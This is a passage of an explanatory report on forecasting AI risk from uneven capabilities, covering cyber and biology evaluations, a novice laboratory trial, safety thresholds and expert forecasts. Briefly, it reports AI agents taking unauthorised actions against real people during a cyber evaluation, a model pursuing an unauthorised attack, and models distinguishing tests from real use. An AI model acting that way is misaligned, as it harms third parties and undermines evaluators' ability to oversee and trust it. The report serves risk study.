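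On Anthropic's own scale, the same results look like a jump. Todd reads them as about 6 months of progress in 2.2 months, which would put Mythos Preview nearly 4 months ahead of the company's earlier trend. *Overview: Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's safety report on the model, says that progress on the index sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where one starts the new trend. Anthropic attributed this to advances by its human researchers, not to AI speeding up its own development.

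The two readings may conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own previous models, while Naam compared it with the whole industry. If Anthropic's earlier models were somewhat behind the industry's best, a jump of several months could have moved the company up to the industry trend but not far past it. An error in Naam's conversion between the scales could also explain the difference.

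If Anthropic's reading is right, the general jump was comparable to the cyber jump, since 4 months falls within the Cyber ECI's interval of 3 to 13. The cyber jump would then need no special explanation. If Naam's reading is right, Mythos Preview was exceptional in cybersecurity and programming but ordinary overall, which fits the separate-abilities explanation better. The comparison is rough in either case, because the cyber trend covers models from all developers, while Anthropic's trend covers only its own.

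Size is another possible cause. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos is larger than Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, so it should gain from its size as well as from the passage of time, and should be expected to land above the trend. The later Claude Opus 4.7 supports this explanation. Anthropic says that it was about 1 point above the pre-Mythos trend, which is within the margin of error, in a passage quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forum post that treats the jump as a possible new trend. This evidence suggests that Mythos Preview was an unusually large model in an otherwise steady series.

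Larger models tend to improve in many fields at once, whether or not those fields share an underlying ability. The evidence therefore suggests that the gain was broader than cybersecurity, but it doesn't show how far the gain extended beyond programming. Biology is a useful next test because it depends much less on programming.

### Written tests of biology

Models passed human experts on written biology questions earlier than they did on most cyber tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions in biology and in chemistry. The questions cover experiment design, laboratory techniques and interpreting the output of scientific software. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

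In 2022, the models scored well below the biologists. They overtook the biologists at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored about 61%, which was about 60% higher than the biologists' 38%. It still answered many of the questions incorrectly. Most people with doctorates in biology are specialists, and none of them knows every topic in such a test. A model that has read about all the topics has an advantage on the test that it may not have in a particular laboratory.

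AISI's other tests come closer to practical work:

- **Protocols.** Models wrote step-by-step instructions for experiments, and other language models marked them out of 10. A score below 5 meant that something essential was missing. Models began to produce feasible instructions in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a real laboratory that selected ones worked.
- **Troubleshooting.** The best models were up to 90% better than human experts at advising someone whose experiment had gone wrong.
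- **Design with software tools.** Models could find the information needed for one genetic design task in online databases, but they struggled to complete the design, for example because they put the parts in the wrong order.

AISI also measured uplift by having people with no scientific background write instructions for an experiment, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

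The 4.7 figure multiplies the odds of success, not the number of people who succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.25, and multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or a success rate of 54%. That would still be a very large effect. Someone who read only these results could reasonably conclude that AI had removed much of what keeps untrained people from doing dangerous laboratory work.

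### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested that conclusion directly in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They had 153 novices attempt a series of biology tasks in a laboratory, using either language models or only the internet. Of the novices with language models, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

These percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The trial found no benefit from the models for completing the whole series, but with nine successes in total it could have missed a moderate one. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with a model to 6 points better, and the upper end would mean that models nearly doubled the success rate.

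The trial does provide evidence against a very large effect. If the advantage in AISI's writing study had carried over fully to the laboratory, it would have multiplied the odds of success by 4.7. That would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 25%, so around 19 of the 77 people with models would have finished, but only four did. Even a multiplier of 2.8, the lower end of AISI's interval, would have produced about 13. The two studies used different tasks and participants, so this calculation is only a guide, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance alone.

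A later analysis estimated that models made success on a typical single task about 1.4 times as likely, though the uncertainty interval included no effect. This effect could be important if real, because gains on separate steps can multiply. If a project had four independent steps and a person had a 50% chance of completing each, the chance of finishing would be about 6%. Raising each chance to 70% would raise the chance of finishing to 24%. The trial's completion rates for the whole series show no sign of such a gain, but too few people finished to rule out a smaller one.

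Several causes could explain why models helped people write instructions but did not clearly help them finish laboratory work. Someone following correct instructions still has to handle equipment accurately and notice when something looks wrong. A novice may not know what to tell the model about a failed experiment, while a written troubleshooting test supplies the relevant facts. The trial measured only the combined result, so it cannot show which of these difficulties reduced the benefit. It is still better evidence of novices' practical ability than any written test, because it measured what they achieved in the laboratory.

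The participants used models from mid-2025. AISI's written results cover roughly the same generation, so the contrast between the two kinds of evidence is not due to a difference in the age of the models. But the trial cannot show what novices could do with 2026 models such as Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. A model that gives clearer advice, reads photographs of an experiment more reliably or asks better questions might help much more. As of December 2026, the result describes models that are more than a year old, and it is not evidence that current ones are harmless.

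Developers have to judge current models without waiting for a trial of this kind. They compare their test results with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they have promised extra safeguards or a delay. According to the unofficial summary of Anthropic's safety report, the company judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for helping create novel chemical or biological weapons. The company reasoned that the model lacked open-ended scientific reasoning, was poor at deciding which hypotheses to pursue, and misjudged its certainty in truly new work.

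That judgement concerns Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, whereas Hong and colleagues studied in their trial whether an untrained person could complete known laboratory tasks. A model could be of little use for inventing a weapon and still help a novice with known techniques, or the reverse, so neither result can substitute for the other.

Mythos Preview, though, was months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity, and Anthropic withheld it from the public, but the company found that it still lacked the scientific judgement needed to cross this biology threshold. This shows that a general model can reach a worrying level in one domain before it does in another. It does not prove that the model's biology capability improved less, because the thresholds for the two domains have no common scale.

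### Why the two domains differ

Cyber tasks are easier to check automatically than practical biology, where confirming that an experiment works requires materials, equipment and time. A program can confirm that a model retrieved a hidden piece of text or gained control of a simulated network, and it can repeat the test thousands of times. A developer who wanted to train for cybersecurity could use the same checks as rewards. Even a developer who avoids such training will usually train on programming, which can be checked in similar ways and builds similar skills.

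Written biology questions are much easier to mark than laboratory work, which may help explain why scores on them rose far ahead of any measured effect in the laboratory. A developer can improve a model's scientific knowledge by pretraining it on text and its reasoning by training it in other subjects, but neither improves the user's manual skill.

In cybersecurity, a model can read code, run commands and see the results without human help, so the system that passes the test could also carry out the attack. In biology, a person has to turn the model's answer into a physical result. A more capable model is therefore more dangerous only to the extent that it helps that person in practice, and this help can increase far less than the test score. The model would depend less on a person if it could control an automated laboratory, a possibility that neither AISI's written tests nor Hong and colleagues'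 trial examined.

Cybersecurity tests are also closer to actual harm than biology tests. A model can affect the outside world during a cyber test, whereas a model that writes a dangerous answer in a biology test has not yet done anything physical. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It later published an investigation of why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack. However, a high score on AISI's ranges does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company, because the ranges had no defenders.

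Cyber ability also spreads quickly beyond the companies that first develop it. In mid-2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on AISI's cyber tests as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws, as the rise in reported flaws suggests, but they benefit only if they repair the flaws before attackers use them.

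Biology may be easier to separate from a model's other abilities. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had removed certain data before pretraining. The removal reduced the dangerous ability without doing similar damage to the rest. Protein models are much narrower than general language models, so the result may not carry over, and AISI found that further training could undo the protection. Still, the dangerous ability depended heavily on particular data, as the separate-abilities explanation predicts. Removing knowledge of cyberattacks from a general model would probably be harder, because much of what an attacker needs is ordinary programming.

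The separation is incomplete, because progress in programming may also give users new abilities in biology. In the same month, AISI tested whether leading coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information, which matters if the tools' owners rely on restricting access to them. An agent that can rebuild such a tool gives its user a specialised ability that the general model lacks. Tests that only ask the model biology questions would miss that ability.

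## Forecasting deployment risk from uneven scores

Deployment risk is the chance and size of the harm from putting a model into use. Developers estimate it before release, when they have test scores but little experience of what people will do with the model. They need to predict how well the model will handle the tasks people give it, what those people could already do without it, and how much harm could result. A single general score is of limited use for this because models are better at some tasks than others, so two models with the same score can carry very different risks.

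### Test tasks and everyday tasks

A benchmark tests a model on one mixture of tasks, but each organisation uses the model for a different mixture. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, argues that the resulting gap between benchmark score and performance in use is predictable. A model does worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation uses it for most are those it handles worst.

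For error rates, the relationship is

error rate in use − error rate on the benchmark = Σ (share in use − share in the benchmark) × error rate,

where the sum covers every kind of task.

Suppose a model makes mistakes on 5% of routine questions and 30% of unusual ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, its error rate is 17.5%. In an organisation where 80% of the questions are unusual, it is 25%. The formula gives the difference:

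(0.2 − 0.5) × 5% + (0.8 − 0.5) × 30% = −1.5% + 9% = 7.5 percentage points.

In an organisation where 80% of the questions are routine, the error rate would be only 10%. A second model that gets 20% of both kinds of question wrong would score worse on the benchmark but be the better choice for the first organisation. A law firm that picks a research tool by its score on exam-style questions risks choosing the wrong one in the same way.

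The mixture also affects how much an improvement helps. If the developer cuts the error rate on unusual questions from 30% to 20%, the benchmark error rate falls by 5 percentage points, but the first organisation's falls by 8. Gans therefore recommends that developers report results by task category, so that each organisation can weight them by its own mix of questions.

Those shares are hard to estimate. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of ten tasks important to their jobs they regularly did and which they had used generative AI for. The ranking of tasks by AI use stayed stable from one survey to the next. But the survey measures how many workers use AI for a task, not how often, and a forecaster needs both.

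Developers can also count the tasks in their own conversation logs. These counts suit forecasts about the same users but not about the whole workforce. In a related problem, estimating AI's effect on employment, Yin and Ogut (2026) found that switching from one platform's logs to another's changed the estimated effect by a factor of 1.9. Logs from the consumer and business versions of one company's product gave effects in opposite directions.

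Nobody has usage logs for an unreleased model, and a capability jump may change what people use a model for. If a new model is much better at programming, programmers will give it longer and riskier jobs.

### Why a better average can leave the same surprises

An earlier paper by the same economist explains why users may run into weak spots more often than an average suggests. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to the supports of a bridge. The model is reliable near a support and less reliable in the middle of a long gap. If the gaps alternate between 2 and 8 metres, their average is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance over the long gaps, so the average gap they experience is

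0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

Someone who could tolerate an average of 6 metres would be wrong to rely on the first figure. Doubling the number of supports shortens the gaps to 1 and 4 metres, but 80% of the walk is still over the 4-metre gaps. In the full mathematical model, where supports fall at random, the average gap the walker experiences is twice the ordinary average, however many supports there are.

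On this account, a larger model can make fewer mistakes overall and still be as uneven as before, relative to its average. This result assumes that new knowledge arrives at random, but developers who find a weakness can train for it, which would fill the longest gaps first. Gans also shows that a user who knows where the gaps are can benefit from a model that would otherwise be too risky, by giving it only the tasks it does well.

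A model's average performance over typical use could understate the risk of misuse, even if it described ordinary users' experience perfectly. Ordinary users bring whatever tasks their jobs require, but an attacker can look for tasks where the model is strong and build a plan around them.

### When one missing ability holds back the rest

Many harmful projects require several abilities, so progress in one of them can have little effect until the others are in place. As an illustration, not an estimate for any real model, suppose that a project has three parts and the model succeeds at them 95%, 95% and 10% of the time. If the parts are independent, the whole project succeeds

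0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10 ≈ 9%

of the time. Raising the weakest rate to 90% raises the chance for the whole project to 81%. Raising one of the strong rates from 95% to 99% would have raised it only from 9.0% to 9.4%.

The rise is large whether or not the parts fail independently. Before the improvement, one part succeeds only 10% of the time, so the project succeeds at most 10% of the time. Afterwards, the parts fail 5%, 5% and 10% of the time, so the chance that any part fails is at most 20%, and the project succeeds at least 80% of the time.

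Repeated attempts can have the same effect as a better model. If an attacker can try the weak part ten times, and each try has an independent 10% chance, at least one will succeed about 65% of the time. The whole project then succeeds about 59% of the time. Retrying is easy when a program can report failure at once, as in many cyberattacks, but difficult when each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory.

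Retrying helps less if the model always fails at certain tasks. METR found that on software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, a model would almost always succeed within ten attempts, but GPT-5 would have failed at roughly a third of these tasks however often it tried.

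Demirer argues that when AI's ability varies sharply between adjacent steps of a job, an improvement can change a company's decisions about several steps at once and abruptly alter how it organises the work.

### When a person supplies the missing ability

The illustration leaves out the user. A person working alone might succeed at the three parts 10%, 20% and 90% of the time, and would then complete the whole project about 2% of the time, compared with 9% for the model. If the person and the model each did the parts they are better at, together they would complete the project 81% of the time, even though the model had not improved.

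Strength in one domain can be enough for a system to have a large effect if people can make up for its weaknesses. *The Shape of AI* gives a harmless example. In two days, researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. They estimated that this would have taken people about 12 years of work. The system could not open supplementary files or email other scientists for unpublished data, but a person can easily do both.

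The calculation assumes that the person and the model divide the work well and lose nothing in passing it between them. The laboratory trial, in which models did not clearly help novices, suggests that the assumption is often false. The people who gain most from an uneven model may be those who already have the practical skills it lacks, so a trial with novices could miss the most dangerous users.

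### Tracking the floor and the spikes

Morris and colleagues, whose jaggedness index compares a model's scores with people's, argue that forecasters should track both a model's floor and its spikes. The floor is its baseline level of general ability, and spikes are the areas where it does much better. Forecasters who watch only the floor may miss a sudden gain in one dangerous field, but if they ignore the floor they may miss general progress, which Morris and colleagues think makes new spikes more likely.

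They also argue that planning a biological attack or carrying out a cyberattack usually requires reasoning, programming and specialist knowledge together, so a higher and more even floor may be a warning that a model can carry out complex plans. The paper represents its authors' opinions, not Google DeepMind's policy, and it offers no data on whether a rising floor predicts spikes.

They make claims in both directions about whether uneven models are safer:

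- **More dangerous.** A model that is superhuman in programming or science but lacks common sense could pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences, or help someone who intends harm.
- **Less dangerous.** A specialist model may be unable to carry out a plan that spans several fields. It would need people to fill the gaps, which gives them more chances to oversee it and makes a loss of control less likely.

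These claims mostly concern different harms, so both can be true. In the illustration, the uneven model succeeds only 9% of the time by itself, which supports the claim that it is safer when nobody helps it. With the right partner, it succeeds 81% of the time, which supports the worry about misuse.

The illustration also shows why a jaggedness index is hard to use as a warning sign. When the weakest success rate rises from 10% to 90%, the standard deviation of the three rates falls from 40 percentage points to about 2. The model's scores become much more even just as it becomes most dangerous on its own. A rise in the index could equally mean that a new spike has appeared. Morris and colleagues suggest that large changes in the index may be an early sign of safety problems, but the direction of a change alone does not show whether risk has gone up or down.

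### How companies set thresholds

Companies set separate capability thresholds for each dangerous domain, rather than a threshold for general ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. Models that reach High need strong safeguards before release, and models that reach Critical also need them during development. The table summarises the April 2025 definitions.

| Domain | High | Critical |
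|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack |
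| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineering assistant | Acts as a superhuman research scientist, or speeds up progress fivefold for several months |

The biology thresholds specify the user's level of expertise. A model that gives only expert-level advice might help a trained biologist but be of little use to a beginner, so testers have to examine the two cases separately. The Critical level also covers a model that needs no human partner when connected to laboratory equipment.

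Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research and misalignment. Google looks for the main ways a model could cause severe harm and sets each critical level at the minimum set of capabilities needed. This works well for a model that lacks only one of those capabilities, because it reaches the level when it gains that capability. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels in some domains for significant but less severe risks.

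Anthropic also judges domains separately, as its different conclusions about Mythos Preview's cyber and biology abilities show.

Domain-specific thresholds help only with the domains a company has listed. OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if, among other criteria, the capability can be measured and the harm would be immediate or irreversible. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company stopped specifically evaluating persuasion, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk. Google still has a critical capability level for manipulation, so the same jump in persuasive ability could trigger a formal safety review at Google but not at OpenAI.

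### Three ways to predict when a model will reach a threshold

**Extrapolating a general index** uses the most data. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen fairly steadily since late 2024, so its trend gives a reasonable idea of the next model's general capability. A trend fitted before reasoning models appeared would have underestimated later progress. Even the newer trend would not have shown how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the cyber trend, and it would have been little help in predicting whether novices could use a model's knowledge in a laboratory.

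Anthropic has also used a general index to look for signs that AI is speeding up AI research. In its system cards, which are its safety reports on new models, it has compared the index's recent slope with its earlier slope. For Mythos Preview, how much the slope increased depended heavily on where the new trend began.

The measured rate of improvement depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose an index had been rising by 1 point a month, then stood at 150 in January, 152 in March and 158 in May. The new rate is 2 points a month if measured from January, twice the old rate, but 3 points a month if measured from March. With so few recent models, one strong release can largely determine the result.

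A steeper slope also does not show what caused it. Anthropic needed internal evidence to attribute the change to its human researchers. OpenAI calls its threshold for a fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator, because the acceleration has to happen before anyone can measure it.

Extrapolating each domain separately would have shown that cyber and laboratory abilities were developing differently. But domain trends are based on fewer results and can change quickly. AISI reported that the cyber time horizon had passed one hour by mid-2025 and was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, the three doublings needed to reach eight hours would have taken until mid-2027, or until about autumn 2026 using AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months per doubling. Mythos Preview was already completing all of AISI's eight-hour tasks by May 2026.

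The first projection was probably about a year too slow, even allowing for the small number of such tasks. AISI had called eight months an upper bound on the doubling time and warned readers not to treat its report as a forecast.

A trend from one domain cannot safely be used to forecast performance in another. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model that can do a day's programming might manage only a few minutes of some other job. Even an accurate forecast of scores within a domain can mislead about harm, as the contrast between the written biology tests and the laboratory trial showed.

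**Testing the dangerous task directly** avoids much of this guesswork but gives little warning. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests run over the previous few days. The tests were rightly run before release, but too late to give outside defenders months to prepare.

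Failing to rule out a dangerous capability is also a weaker finding than showing that a model has it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several developers that added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices trying to make biological weapons. The report warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict a model's real-world usefulness or risk, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A direct test can therefore miss a danger if the model behaves differently under test or the testers give it poor tools. Using a direct test to forecast the next model's risk also requires data on the trend across models.

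### Combining trends with direct tests

Google's framework partly combines the three methods. Google tests a new frontier model against the critical levels before its first public release. For later versions, it considers factors such as size and general benchmark results to decide whether the model has changed enough to need a full reassessment. Google also sets "alert thresholds" below the critical levels to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

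Where to set an alert depends on how fast the capability is forecast to grow. Suppose the critical level is an eight-hour time horizon and full assessments take place every six months. If the horizon doubles every eight months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/8), or about 1.7, between assessments, so the alert should be at about 4.8 hours. If it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 2.8, and the alert should be at about 2.8 hours.

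A company that assumed a doubling time of eight months when the true figure was four could assess a model with a time horizon just below 4.8 hours and find no cause for alarm. By the next assessment, the horizon would be over 13 hours. Google says it may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress speeds up. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, whose policies cover how often to test.

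General benchmarks can be a poor guide to whether a model needs retesting, because extra training could improve a new version in one dangerous domain while barely changing its general scores. Google may run short versions of its dangerous-capability tests in such cases, which would reduce the problem, but its framework does not require them every time. Running a short test in each domain for every new version would be safer.

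### The record of expert forecasters

Experts have often underestimated AI progress, which limits how well their judgement can fill the gaps between these methods. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists put the chance of an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of earlier predictions, put it at 2.3%. Two companies reported gold-medal scores for their systems in July 2025. One surprising result does not prove that a probability was wrong, but both groups also gave low chances to the scores that models reached on several other benchmarks.

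In 2026 the institute judged from new benchmark results that the median expert on its panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

In another of its studies, published in 2025, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but later testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

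The experts' forecast of when a model would reach this score was at least five years too late. Nobody can yet check their estimate that such a score would make an epidemic five times as likely, and the laboratory trial is a reason to doubt it. A forecaster should therefore expect the next high score earlier than the experts predict, but should not raise the estimate of harm by the same proportion without evidence about what people can do with the model.
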